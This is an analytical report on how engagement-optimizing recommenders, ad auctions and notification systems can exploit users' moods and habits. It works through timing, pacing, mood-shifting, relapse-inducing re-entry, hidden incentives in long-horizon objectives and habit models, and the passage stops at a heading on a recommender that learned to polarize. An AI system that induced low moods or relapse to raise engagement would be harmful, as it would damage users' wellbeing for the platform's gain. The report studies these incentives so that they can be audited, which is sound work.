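# How Engagement-Optimizing Recommenders and Ads Shape Users' Wellbeing Over Time

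## What it means to exploit a person's changing wellbeing

Recommender systems are programs that choose and order what each person sees on a website or app, usually without a search. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists social media, news, streaming, shopping and ad targeting among the uses of these systems. Companies commonly train or tune them to raise engagement, which means any use that a platform can count, such as clicks, minutes watched, purchases and return visits. An engagement optimizer is a ranking, notification or ad-delivery system with that aim.

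People who use these platforms change from day to day. They tire of a favorite song, or return to a habit they gave up a few months earlier. An engagement optimizer can gain from such changes, and often the user gains too. The optimizer exploits a change in how a person feels when it draws engagement from that change and leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### One notification, two evenings

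Suppose a woman wants to spend less time on a social app, and on Sunday she deletes its shortcut from her phone's home screen. On Thursday she is home alone and feeling low. At 9:40 p.m. she gets a notification that an old friend has posted holiday photos. She opens the app, likes two pictures, stays for 35 minutes and comes back the next morning.

She may have phoned the friend afterwards and arranged to meet, or kept scrolling through other people's holiday posts and gone to bed late, lonelier than before and annoyed that she had broken her resolution. The platform would log the same data in both cases: one notification opened within a minute, 35 minutes of use, two likes, and a return visit within a day.

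A record of her mood would help, but it would not settle the matter either. If she felt worse at 11 p.m. than at 9:30, that may have happened without the notification too, and only a comparison with similar evenings without one could show whether it made a difference. The answer also depends on the period considered. Her momentary wellbeing is how good or bad she feels at a given hour, and her wellbeing path is the sequence of those feelings over days, weeks or months. Her evaluative wellbeing is her judgment of how her life, or the past month of it, is going. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) makes nearly the same distinction between "affective" and "cognitive" wellbeing, and reports that the two change at different rates after major life events. After the birth of a child, they move in opposite directions. An app could therefore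 improve someone's mood on many evenings and still leave them dissatisfied with the year.

### How feeds, ad auctions and notifications work

Instagram's main feed ranks posts in the usual way. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system gathers posts from the accounts a user follows and removes those that break the rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 700. Further models predict whether the user would like each post, skip it, send it to a friend, visit the author's profile or linger over it. The system uses these predictions to give about 500 posts a relevance score, then sorts them by score.

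Meta's *Instagram Feed Ranking System Card*, from 2022, explains how predictions affect the order: a post climbs with the probability of an action and with the weight that the company puts on that action. In its simplest form this is a weighted sum,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is its weight. Say that a like has weight 1, a share by direct message 5, and a skip −0.5. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a share and 30% of a skip, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.05. Post B has chances of 20%, 1% and 50%, and scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0. Post A goes first, although the user is twice as likely to like Post B. (These numbers are invented; the real models are more complicated.) TikTok also combines predicted likes, shares, comments and skips into one score per video. Some ingredients are closer to a user's own judgment. Facebook,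 according to Meta's *Ranking and content*, asks people in surveys whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile.

Most of these predictions concern the next few moments, but Instagram also estimates how likely the first post is to keep the user in the feed for the rest of the session. An optimizer's horizon is how far into the future it counts the results of a choice, and an optimizer that counts only the next response is myopic. The first-post prediction has a horizon of one session, which is longer than a click but much shorter than the weeks a habit takes to form.

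Advertisements often come from a different system with its own objective, as Stray and colleagues point out. When a slot opens on a Meta platform, the ads aimed at that user compete in an auction. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the likelihood that this user will take the action the advertiser has chosen as a goal. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers, lists link clicks, app installs and post engagement among the possible goals. An advertiser who picks installs reaches people who are more likely to install the app.

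Multiplying each bid by the estimated chance of a response matters for wellbeing. For example, a betting app might bid $40 per install and a shoe shop $2 per click, with equal quality scores. In the afternoon, a user has a 0.1% chance of installing the app and a 3% chance of clicking on the shoes, so the shoes win by 6 cents to 4. After midnight, the estimated chance of an install doubles and the betting app wins by 8 cents to 6. The betting company didn't ask to target tired or unhappy people, but the formula will still favor showing them its ad if the model's inputs carry some trace of their state and that state makes them more likely to install.

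Firms that bid for ad space in real-time web auctions calculate their bids in a similar way. *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue* (2024) describes the standard bid as the advertiser's value for a sale times the probability that the display will lead to one. This bid maximizes the immediate payoff, but according to the paper, maximizing the total payoff over a series of displays can require a different bid.

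A notification system must also decide whether to interrupt the user at all. Facebook's system decides separately whether to show an item inside the app and whether to push it to the phone. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the predictions behind these decisions, including how likely the user is to click, to open the app, and to turn off push notifications. One recurring input is how long the user has been inactive. Instagram sends most notifications immediately. According to Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system*, it sends less urgent ones at the time it predicts will get the best engagement and response.

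A myopic system always sends a notification, because the notification can bring a visit now, while the annoyance builds up later. *Should I send this notification?* (2022), by a team at Twitter, makes this argument. The team modeled how each notification changes a user's behavior over several days, and decided when to send using reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system to collect reward over a series of choices. The new system sent fewer notifications than the rules of thumb it replaced, people opened a larger share of them, and engagement on the platform stayed level.

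LinkedIn's version is explicit enough to work through. In *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), the system estimates how much a notification would lift the chance of a visit within a set period. The lift grows with the time since the last notification, and the system sends when the lift passes a threshold, κ. A variant that sometimes performed better divides the lift by the chance that the user would visit anyway:

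lift ÷ P(visit without a notification) > κ

With κ at 0.1, a user who has an 80% chance of visiting unprompted gets a notification only if it raises that chance by at least 8 percentage points. For a user with a 10% chance, 1 point is enough. The paper presents the variant as a way to personalize how many notifications each member receives, but it also sets a lower threshold for people who seldom come back on their own, some of whom are trying to stay away.

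### Getting used to things

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of pleasure or displeasure as a person gets used to its cause. In 1971 the psychologists Brickman and Campbell compared it to a treadmill. They argued that each gain in happiness raises the standard by which a person judges the next one, so only a constant stream of new pleasures could keep anyone above neutral.

Seven years later, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) reported the famous test, which compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took less pleasure in ordinary events. The accident victims rated themselves above the midpoint of the happiness scale, and many readers concluded that people get used to almost anything.

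The data do not support that reading. Luhmann and Intelisano explain that the groups were too small to reveal a weak effect, and that a single round of interviews cannot show whether the groups differed beforehand. The accident victims were less happy than the controls by about 0.75 standard deviations, which is a large gap. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022), a paper on recommender systems, nonetheless cites the study as evidence that major life events had a negligible effect on happiness.

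Surveys that follow the same people for years give a better picture, and *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) used them to revise the theory. Most people's resting level of wellbeing is above neutral, but it differs from person to person and can change. In a German sample followed for 17 years, 24% of people reported significantly different wellbeing in the last five years than in the first five. People adapted fairly quickly to marriage, but about eight years after the death of a spouse they had still not quite adapted. People with a total disability stayed 1.2 standard deviations below their earlier life satisfaction. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) found little sign that men adapt to unemployment.

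The measured effect of marriage on life satisfaction depends on the comparison. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study that matched people who married with similar people who did not. Those who married returned to their old level of satisfaction, but over the same years the unmarried fell below theirs. Marriage therefore had a lasting benefit that would not show up in a before-and-after chart of the married people alone. Charting a user's mood before and after they join a platform can mislead in the same way.

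Watching a video clip is a much smaller event than divorce or disability. Curmei and colleagues collect experiments on smaller experiences, all with ratings on a 100-point scale. Students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points in three days. Enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between its tenth second and the end of its first minute, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These experiments show that enjoyment of content fades quickly, but they don't show how this affects wellbeing over time, because the exposures were short and people rated the item rather than their day. Variety seems to slow the fading. Luhmann and Intelisano cite a model in which varied pleasures keep their effect longer than repeated ones, with early support from one short longitudinal study.

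### Four patterns

Timing means acting when a person's mood or circumstances make them easier to influence against their own interest, whether or not the system caused that vulnerability. A scheduler that looks for the hour when a person is most likely to respond may pick a lunch break or a bout of insomnia, and either one meets its objective.

Pacing means spacing out rewards so that their appeal does not fade. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) describes how LinkedIn spreads non-urgent notifications, such as a colleague's work anniversary, over days or weeks, and Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports penalties on notifications that resemble recent ones. Users probably welcome much of this. But boredom is also one way people limit their use, and a feed that never goes stale removes that limit. Pacing becomes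 exploitation when it keeps people using a product past the point where they would have been better off leaving.

Mood-shifting means changing how a person feels so that they use the platform more later. It requires a longer optimization horizon than the other forms of exploitation. A myopic optimizer may well depress someone by accident, but its training doesn't reward it for extra use the next day. If training also counts next week's visits, the optimizer is rewarded for mood changes that increase them, whether the person feels better or worse.

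Re-entry means drawing back people who have quit or cut down. A person who returns to use after trying to stop has relapsed. The platform's retention, the share of users who keep coming back over a set period, rises by the same amount whether the person relapsed or had merely been busy and was glad of the reminder.

### Learned, designed or sold

Each of these patterns can arise in three ways. A system may learn it from data without anyone asking for it, as when the betting ad in the example above drifted towards midnight. Staff may design it, as Instagram's engineers did when they wrote and calibrated its penalties on repetitive notifications. Or a company may sell it by offering advertisers access to people at chosen moments or in chosen moods. Real systems mix the three. In a single ad auction, the advertiser buys an outcome, engineers have set the formula, and a trained model estimates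 the probability of that outcome.

Whether a pattern was designed, sold or learned affects what evidence an investigator can find and how a company can fix it. A designed pattern should appear in specifications and internal messages, and a sold one in pitches to clients. A learned pattern may leave no documents, so finding nothing in company files is weak evidence that the pattern doesn't exist. A company can delete a rule or withdraw a product, but a learned pattern is likely to return in the next model unless the training objective changes.

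### Five questions to ask of any system

A charge of exploitation is a chain of separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Does the objective reward the pattern? For the woman with the deleted shortcut, this asks whether the system scores higher when it brings back someone who is lonely and cutting down.
2. Can the system detect the state? It needs no label for loneliness, since the hour, the days since her last visit and her past responses may stand in for one.
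3. Can the system change the state? Mood-shifting depends on this link. Timing does not, because the system only has to find her on a bad evening.
4. Does it do so in practice? A system with the incentive and the means may still fail to act on them, because the signal is faint, the horizon is short or a rule stands in the way.
5. Is the user worse off? That requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, over a stretch of time long enough to matter to her.

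Meta's public description of Facebook notifications provides partial evidence about re-entry. The system predicts whether a push notification will make someone open the app, partly from how long they have been inactive. An incentive to target people who have quit is therefore plausible, and the system has a rough way to detect them. The listed inputs, which may be incomplete, include nothing about mood and nothing that would distinguish someone who has quit from someone on holiday. The description doesn't cover whether Meta exploits re-entry in practice or whether users are harmed.

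## Modelling a user who adapts and forms habits

How recommendations change a user over time determines whether a feed can alter how that person feels and whether the change leaves them worse off. Most recommender systems ignore this effect and learn from past clicks and ratings as though a person's tastes stayed the same.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, used comics to test the assumption that tastes are fixed. They paid online workers to read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each one from 1 to 9. One group of 40 people read the five series in rotation, while another group of 38 read the same comics one series at a time. If tastes were fixed, the order would not affect the ratings. But three of the five series were rated 0.29 to 0.57 points higher in rotation, in a session that lasted less than half an hour.

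Several models allow for such changes. They differ mainly in what the user carries over from one recommendation to the next, which may be a changed taste, a higher standard, temporary boredom or a habit.

### Three rules for changing tastes

Curmei and colleagues turn three psychological effects into rules for updating a user's tastes. They describe the user by a list of numbers, π, and each item by a list of the same length, v. We can picture both lists as arrows. The user rates an item highly when the two arrows are long and point the same way. After each recommendation, π moves, and a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how far.

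Mere exposure is the tendency to like what one sees often. The rule is

change in π = γ(v − π)

so the user's tastes move a fraction γ of the way towards whatever the system showed, whether or not the user enjoyed it. With γ at 0.1, seven showings of one item carry the user's tastes just over halfway to it. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra showing of a product's shape raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. The gain shrank to 0.03 when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

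Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what brought a good result and avoid what brought a bad one. The rule is

change in π = γ|s| × (sign(s) × v − π)

where s is the user's surprise. After a pleasant surprise, tastes move towards the item. After a disappointment they move towards its opposite, −v, and a bigger surprise means a bigger move. Surprise should be the latest rating minus an average of earlier ratings in which recent ones count more. The formula printed in the paper subtracts the other way round, which would drive users away from anything better than they expected. That contradicts both the paper's description of the effect and its account of the simulations, so anyone who reuses the formula should reverse the sign. (The paper also passes the difference through an arctangent to keep it between −1 and 1, but an arctangent runs to about ±1.57 and needs rescaling.)

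For hedonic adaptation the rule is

change in π = γ(π̄ − π)

where π̄ is a fixed baseline. The recommended item does not appear in this rule at all. A person who has picked up a taste for sports clips drifts back to their old tastes whatever the feed shows.

Curmei and colleagues simulated users who followed these rules under several recommenders. The "greedy" recommender always showed the item with the highest predicted rating. Softmax recommenders chose at random but favored highly rated items to an adjustable degree. Under mere exposure, the greedy recommender drew the user's tastes all the way to one item and kept showing it. With softmax, tastes wandered around the map while ratings stayed fairly steady.

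Operant conditioning produced cycles in which the user's interest rose and then collapsed. The user starts with no expectations, so the first good item is a pleasant surprise. Tastes move towards it, the next rating is higher, and the greedy recommender shows it again. Eventually expectations catch up, and a slight disappointment pushes tastes in almost the opposite direction. Ratings start to fall, but the recommender keeps showing the same item because it is still the best match. Expectations lag behind the falling ratings, so each disappointment is larger than the last, until the user has lost interest in everything. Once the memory of the earlier, higher ratings has faded, some other item comes as a pleasant surprise and the cycle begins again. Softmax recommenders often produced milder versions of this cycle, with larger and faster swings the more strongly the recommender favored top-rated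 items.

Hedonic adaptation alone took every user back to the baseline. Combined with either of the other rules, it limited how far tastes strayed.

None of this came from platform data. Curmei and colleagues did not fit their rules to real users and do not claim that the rules would fit well. They also found no reports of such swings in the psychology research they reviewed, and suggest that their formula may overstate the effect of disappointments. Someone with access to a live system could test the predicted oscillation.

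In a simulation, Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. For users who followed the mere-exposure rule, it beat softmax on both engagement and the diversity of what they consumed, so a platform that tracked only those two metrics would have recorded an improvement. The recommender achieved these gains by shifting users' tastes faster.

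### When the standard moves

The baseline in that adaptation rule is fixed, so a recommender cannot gain anything lasting from it. On the hedonic treadmill, the baseline moves with experience, and a small invented example shows how an optimizer could use that movement.

Let c be the quality of the content at each step and b the user's baseline, the quality they have come to expect. Enjoyment is c − b. After each step the baseline moves a fraction a of the way towards what the user has just seen:

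new b = b + a(c − b)

The term in brackets is the enjoyment itself, so enjoyment at any step equals the change in b divided by a. Adding up the steps, the intermediate changes cancel and leave

total enjoyment = (final b − starting b) ÷ a

If quality always lies between 0 and 1 and the baseline starts in that range, the baseline stays there. With a = 0.5, total enjoyment therefore can't exceed 2, however long the person uses the product and whatever order the content comes in.

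The table compares two schedules, both starting from a baseline of 0. One always shows content of quality 1, and the other alternates between 1 and 0.

| Step | Baseline, constant quality | Enjoyment, constant quality | Baseline, alternating quality | Enjoyment, alternating quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.625 | −0.625 |
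| Long run | 1 | 0 | 1/3, then 2/3 | +2/3, then −2/3 |

A user shown items of constant quality enjoys them at first and then feels nothing. When good and bad items alternate, the user settles into a cycle in which each good item feels good only because the one before it was bad.

Now suppose that engagement is proportional to enjoyment when enjoyment is positive, and zero otherwise. Alternating quality then produces an average engagement of 1/3 per step for as long as it continues, while engagement under constant quality fades to zero. If good and bad moments count equally in the user's wellbeing, the gains and losses cancel out. If bad moments count double, the user loses an average of 1/3 per step, but engagement does not change.

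A myopic optimizer would never find this schedule, because good content always brings more immediate engagement than bad content. An optimizer that looks two steps ahead can find it. At a baseline of 0.8, two good items in a row bring engagement of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while a bad item followed by a good one brings 0 + 0.6 = 0.6.

The example assumes that people adapt completely, and they often don't. If the baseline moves towards only 80% of the quality shown, constant good content gives lasting enjoyment of 0.2 per step and alternation gives 0.1, so the user is better off with the steady feed. Alternation still gets more engagement, about 0.37 to 0.2. Partial adaptation therefore makes alternation harmful to the user, rather than just useless. These results depend on bad content making later good content feel better, and on users sitting through the bad content rather than leaving. Both assumptions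 are easy to check by randomizing the order of items and collecting ratings.

### Boredom that wears off

Boredom with a particular song or joke usually passes. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, built a model around that fact. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the rewards. Here each option has its own level of satiation, which rises when the algorithm picks it and decays when it doesn't:

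new satiation = carry-over × (old satiation + 1 if just shown)

enjoyment = base enjoyment − sensitivity × satiation

The full model adds random noise to satiation. Without this noise, a song with base enjoyment 3, carry-over 0.5 and sensitivity 3 gives enjoyment of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 when played three times in a row. After a rest of two steps, the next play gives 2.34.

If all the options have the same three parameters and there is no noise, the greedy policy is optimal and rotates through them. If they differ, holding a favorite back can give a higher total reward. Suppose song A is worth 1.75 when fresh and song B is worth 1, with carry-over 0.5 and sensitivity 1. Playing A three times gives 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Playing A, B, A gives 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25.

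That is a benign form of pacing, because the algorithm is maximizing the listener's enjoyment. If the reward were minutes of use, the same calculation would space out favorites to keep people listening. It would not need to plan far ahead. In simulations with five options, computing an exact 30-step plan took 1,610 seconds, while planning at most 15 steps ahead took under 2 seconds and produced a similar total reward.

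Those experiments used no human subjects, and the model leaves out some obvious features of boredom. For instance, it treats every option separately, so eating too often at one pizzeria does not make the diner tire of another. The comics experiment raises a more serious problem. Satiation predicts that people will prefer rotation to repetition, and those who read comics less than daily did so for all five series. But daily readers preferred the blocks for all five, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. Each of these groups had only 16 to 23 people, so the split needs to be replicated. If it holds, a satiation model fitted to the average user wrongly predicts that the most devoted users prefer rotation.

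*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) reports that, on data from the music service Last.fm, one standard algorithm became steadily worse at predicting users' next choices as exploration increased. On film ratings, accuracy changed less. These results don't support the idea that more variety always helps, though predicting the next choice is only a rough measure of benefit to the user.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, combine boredom with its opposite, the momentum that good recommendations build up. Their equations come from ecology, where they describe predators and prey:

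change in visit rate = visit rate × (pull × interest − decay)

change in interest = interest × (recovery × (1 − interest) − drain × visit rate)

High interest raises the visit rate, but frequent visits use up interest, and visits then fall sharply until interest recovers. These swings shrink over time as visits and interest approach steady levels. A suggested break temporarily stops interest from raising the visit rate and visits from using up interest, so visits slow down while interest grows back.

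Solving for the steady level shows that breaks raise the long-run visit rate if the pull is more than twice the decay. If the pull is four times the decay, answering half of all visits with a break raises the visit rate by a third. But that rate includes the visits that end in a break, and people see a third fewer items. Whether such a policy increases "engagement" depends on whether the platform counts visits or items seen. Saig and Rosenfeld present breaks as a way to protect wellbeing, and their method produced more interactions than myopic policies in tests on simulated users built from two real datasets. Their objective has no term for wellbeing, however, so a user who loses interest and quits matters in this model only as lost engagement.

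### Habit as a stock

Boredom makes past use weaken the pull of future use, while habit strengthens it. Economists usually model habit with a habit stock, a number that grows with past use and raises the pull of future use. The standard version comes from Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. In discrete steps, the stock S changes like this:

new S = (1 − δ) × S + use

where δ is the share of the stock that fades in each period. The person's wellbeing depends on current use, on the stock and on everything else they consume.

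Two properties make a harmful habit. Reinforcement means that more use now leads to more use later. Tolerance means that the same amount of use satisfies less when past use has been heavier. A larger stock makes the next hour more attractive, but someone who looks ahead also sees that the hour will add to a growing harm. Becker and Murphy show that use feeds on itself when

(σ + 2δ) × A > B

Here A is how much the stock raises the appeal of further use, B is how quickly the harm accelerates as the stock grows, and σ is the person's impatience. Impatient people are more prone to harmful habits because they give less weight to future harm.

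When reinforcement is strong enough, the model has a tipping point. In an example with invented numbers, a fifth of the stock S fades each week, and a person uses the app for 0.3 × S − 1 hours a week, or zero if that is negative. At S = 10, the person uses the app for 2 hours, which replaces the 2 units that fade. At S = 9, they add 1.7 and lose 1.8, so the habit dwindles to nothing. At S = 11, they add 2.3 and lose 2.2, so it grows. In Becker and Murphy's fuller version, growth can level off at a higher, stable amount of use.

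A single bad week can therefore have lasting effects. If the person at S = 9 is lonely and spends two extra hours on the app, the stock rises to 10.9, and use keeps climbing after the loneliness has passed. Becker and Murphy make this argument about soldiers who took up drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War. Most stopped after coming home, but many did not. The same reasoning explains why strong addictions tend to end "cold turkey", since once the stock drops below the tipping point, it falls quickly to zero.

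The theory is "rational" because it assumes that people foresee all this and follow a consistent plan. This assumption can be tested. If smokers look ahead, announcing a future price rise should reduce smoking today, whereas purely myopic smokers would not respond until the price changed. For a free app, the test could use an announced future limit instead of a price rise. Becker and Murphy point to the fall in American smoking after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, by one estimate 34% per person over 11 years. This shows that smokers cared about later harm, though people can heed a health warning without planning their consumption years ahead.

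The assumption also determines what the model concludes about welfare. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, but in their model addicts would be even unhappier without the addictive good, because they have already chosen the best path open to them. By that logic, the woman who deleted her app's shortcut on Sunday and came back on Thursday was carrying out her plan. An analyst can use the model to predict her visits without accepting what it implies about her wellbeing.

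### A habit model of short video

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fit a habit stock to two public datasets. One, called THU, holds about a million interactions by 10,000 volunteers on a mobile video platform. The other, KuaiRec, covers 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou over two months of 2020, and almost all of them saw all 3,327 of its videos. The fitted equation is

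utility = aC − ½bC² + wCT

where C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video and T is the stock left by earlier videos in the same session. The coefficient a measures the initial benefit of watching and b how fast it tails off. The coefficient w measures reinforcement, and Xu and colleagues treat a value above zero as a sign of addiction.

They found a positive w in both datasets. Utility rose with watching time up to an average of 6.7 minutes in THU and 4.9 minutes in KuaiRec, and then declined. When they applied the same method to an online shopping site, they found almost no such pattern. People who had watched fewer than 100 videos had a w close to zero, and those who had watched 100 to 200 had the highest. The heaviest users had a moderate w, and their utility rose for longer before declining.

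Calling this "addiction" goes beyond what the equation can show. Platforms do not record utility, so Xu and colleagues construct it by adding the predicted chance of a click to the share of the video that the person watched. This puts watching time on both sides of the equation, so some of the fit follows from the definition. The stock also fades quickly. At the setting they use, the previous video counts for 10% of its value and the one before it for 1%. (The printed formula discounts from the start of the session instead, which would make the first video dominate; this looks like a mistake.) The stock resets after any gap of more than an hour. The equation therefore describes momentum within one sitting and cannot show whether people return next week or relapse after quitting. It also does not model tolerance, because with a positive w, a larger stock can only raise utility. The decline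 after the peak has to come from the b term.

Two of the supporting comparisons are also weak. Xu and colleagues say that their peaks agree with an earlier finding of 5.63 minutes, but that figure is the average time students spent on lecture videos. They also report that young people are more prone to addiction, citing shares of 35.9% for the young, 34.1% for the middle-aged and 30.0% for the old. These add up to 100%, so they seem to be each age group's share of the addicted users. Comparing risk would require knowing how many people of each age were in the data.

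To test remedies, Xu and colleagues trained a language model called AddictSim to simulate users. It predicts how long a person will spend on the next video, based on the last five they watched. The fitted equation supplied the rewards during training, first with average coefficients and then with each user's own. On the THU data, AddictSim's error in predicting how much a user watched in a session was 11% lower than that of the best rival training method.

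They then reordered the videos in each session with two algorithms that spread attention more evenly across categories. The simulated peak came at about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and w turned negative. Xu and colleagues conclude that diversity can disrupt addictive patterns. But they used the same equation to train the simulated users and to measure their addiction, and they didn't test the reordered feeds on real people. The algorithms also moved less popular videos up the list, so the simulated users may have lost interest sooner because they liked the videos less.

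Satiation models predict the opposite effect, because people stay longer when variety gives their interest in each kind of content time to recover. Xu and colleagues argue both that similar videos prolong engagement and that similarity is a main cause of fatigue. In their conclusion, they add that platforms could use AddictSim to schedule content so that adult users keep coming back without burning out. Designers cannot assume that a more varied feed will reduce compulsive use.

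### Choosing a model

Researchers should choose a model based on the claim they are investigating. A claim about one evening's scrolling needs a model of boredom or momentum over minutes, while a claim about relapse needs a variable for accumulated habit that persists for weeks. Each model also rules out some behavior, and it helps to know beforehand whether the available data could reveal that behavior.

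| Model | Suited to claims about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Tastes that the feed itself creates | Extra showings, assigned at random, don't raise liking |
| Operant conditioning | Expectation and disappointment | Reactions to an item don't depend on how good earlier items were |
| Fixed baseline | How long a change in taste lasts | Tastes stay changed long after the content stops |
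| Moving baseline | Alternating good and bad content | Steady good content stays just as enjoyable, or bad content doesn't improve what follows |
| Satiation and recovery | Spacing and repetition | Ratings don't fall with repeats, or don't recover after a gap |
| Interest with breaks | Visits over weeks | Random breaks never raise later visits |
| Habit stock | Persistence and relapse | A random cut in use leaves later use unchanged |
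| Rational addiction | Whether users plan ahead | Announcing a future limit doesn't change use today |

Most of these tests need an experiment, and many analysts have only usage logs. One of these models, or two of them combined, can be made to fit almost any rise and fall in a log. Research on rational addiction had a similar problem with its usual test, which explained consumption in one period by consumption in the periods before and after it. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied this test to ordinary groceries and found that milk, eggs and oranges were "rationally addictive". Households that buy a lot of milk one month usually buy a lot in the months before and after, so the test can give a positive result without any addiction.

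In an earlier analysis of Canadian data, milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, reanalyzed the same data using future prices instead of future consumption. Milk now looked like a plain habit with no forward planning, while cigarettes still looked addictive. *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2022) calls theories of rational addiction "empirically unfalsifiable", which seems too strong for the part that concerns prices.

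The short-video result has the same problem as the milk example. Some people, on some evenings, are more absorbed than others and watch each video for longer. This makes w positive even if earlier watching had no effect. An easy check would be to shuffle the order of the videos within each session and fit the equation again. If w stayed positive after the shuffle, it could not be measuring the effect of earlier videos.

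A random break is a harder test. Suppose a platform pauses the accounts of a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers for a week. If satiation dominates, the paused users should come back keener and use the app more than the others for a while, but if habit dominates, their stock of habit will have shrunk and they should use it less. In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, they start slowly and then overshoot. Satiation and habit could still cancel each other out, so a null result would be hard to interpret, but if an analyst writes down the expected curve before the pause, the results can at least show whether that prediction was wrong.

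Even in a good experiment of this kind, usage data may show that a person has a habit without showing whether they want it. Dragone and Raggi note that economists have also written a version of the theory in which people lack self-control and break their own plans. Its predictions about consumption are too similar to the original's for a sharp test to separate the two. To find out whether a return to an app is a relapse, researchers have to ask people beforehand how much they mean to use it.

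## Checking whether the objective rewards changing a user's mood

Even if a feed can lower people's moods, its objective may not reward doing so. That depends on how far into the future its training counts results and on how the company chooses between versions of the system. An auditor can examine both before measuring anyone's mood.

### Predictors, bandits and planners

Suppose a feed can show either a recipe or an angry argument about a local crime. Engineers train a next-click ranker on past logs to predict whether a reader will click each post, and it puts the post the reader is more likely to click first. If the argument upsets a reader who then scrolls late into the night, the training objective doesn't reward the ranker for the extra scrolling.

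A bandit sometimes shows a post with an uncertain reward to learn more about it, but the reward is still the user's response to that post. The usual method treats the next visit as unaffected by what the bandit showed last time.

Reinforcement learning drops that assumption. The system tries to maximize

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the engagement from this session, r₂ the engagement from the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At γ = 0 only the present session matters, while at γ = 0.9 a session ten visits from now still counts for 35% of the present one. Of the three methods, only this one directly rewards a choice for what it does to the user's later state. The unit of time also matters. If each step is a post and the sum stops at the end of the session, training can reward a mood that lasts 20 minutes but not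 one that brings the person back tomorrow.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between whether an incentive exists and whether a system learns to act on it. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn the behavior given enough training, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. On a platform where low moods would raise engagement, the incentive to cause them can therefore be present but hidden, and a myopic ranker can run for years without learning to do so.

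### A user with two moods

An invented example shows how the horizon changes the best choice. A user's mood is either good or low and can change between sessions.

| User's mood and content | Length of session | Chance that the mood changes |
|---|---|---|
| Good mood, neutral content | 12 minutes | 5% |
| Good mood, provoking content | 10 minutes | 50% |
| Low mood, any content | 20 minutes | 20% |

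A myopic system shows neutral content to a user in a good mood, because 12 minutes is more than 10. Over many sessions, neutral content leaves the user low 20% of the time (5 ÷ 25) and provoking content 71% of the time (50 ÷ 70). The average sessions are

neutral: 0.80 × 12 + 0.20 × 20 = 13.6 minutes

provoking: 0.29 × 10 + 0.71 × 20 = 17.1 minutes

To see how far ahead a system must look before it prefers provoking content, let D be the extra engagement, discounted by γ, that it can expect from a user who is low. Provoking content gives up 2 minutes now and raises the chance of a low mood by 45 percentage points, so it pays when

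0.45 × γ × D > 2

Under neutral content, a low user's session is 8 minutes longer than another user's. Of the users who are low now, 80% will be low next time, compared with 5% of the others, so 75% of the difference carries over from each session to the next. Therefore D = 8 ÷ (1 − 0.75γ), and the objective rewards provoking content once γ exceeds about 0.39. Even an objective that gives later sessions very little weight can meet this threshold. At γ = 0.4, the next session counts 40% as much as the present one, and the session after that counts 16% as much.

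The result also depends on the assumption that low-mood sessions last 20 minutes. If they lasted less than about 13.1 minutes, neutral content would give the higher long-run average, and even the most patient optimizer would choose it. Whether a platform profits from low moods therefore depends on how people behave when they are low. Some may scroll for longer and others may put the phone away. The example also assumes that content can change a person's mood, which needs separate evidence.

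### A recommender that learned to polarize

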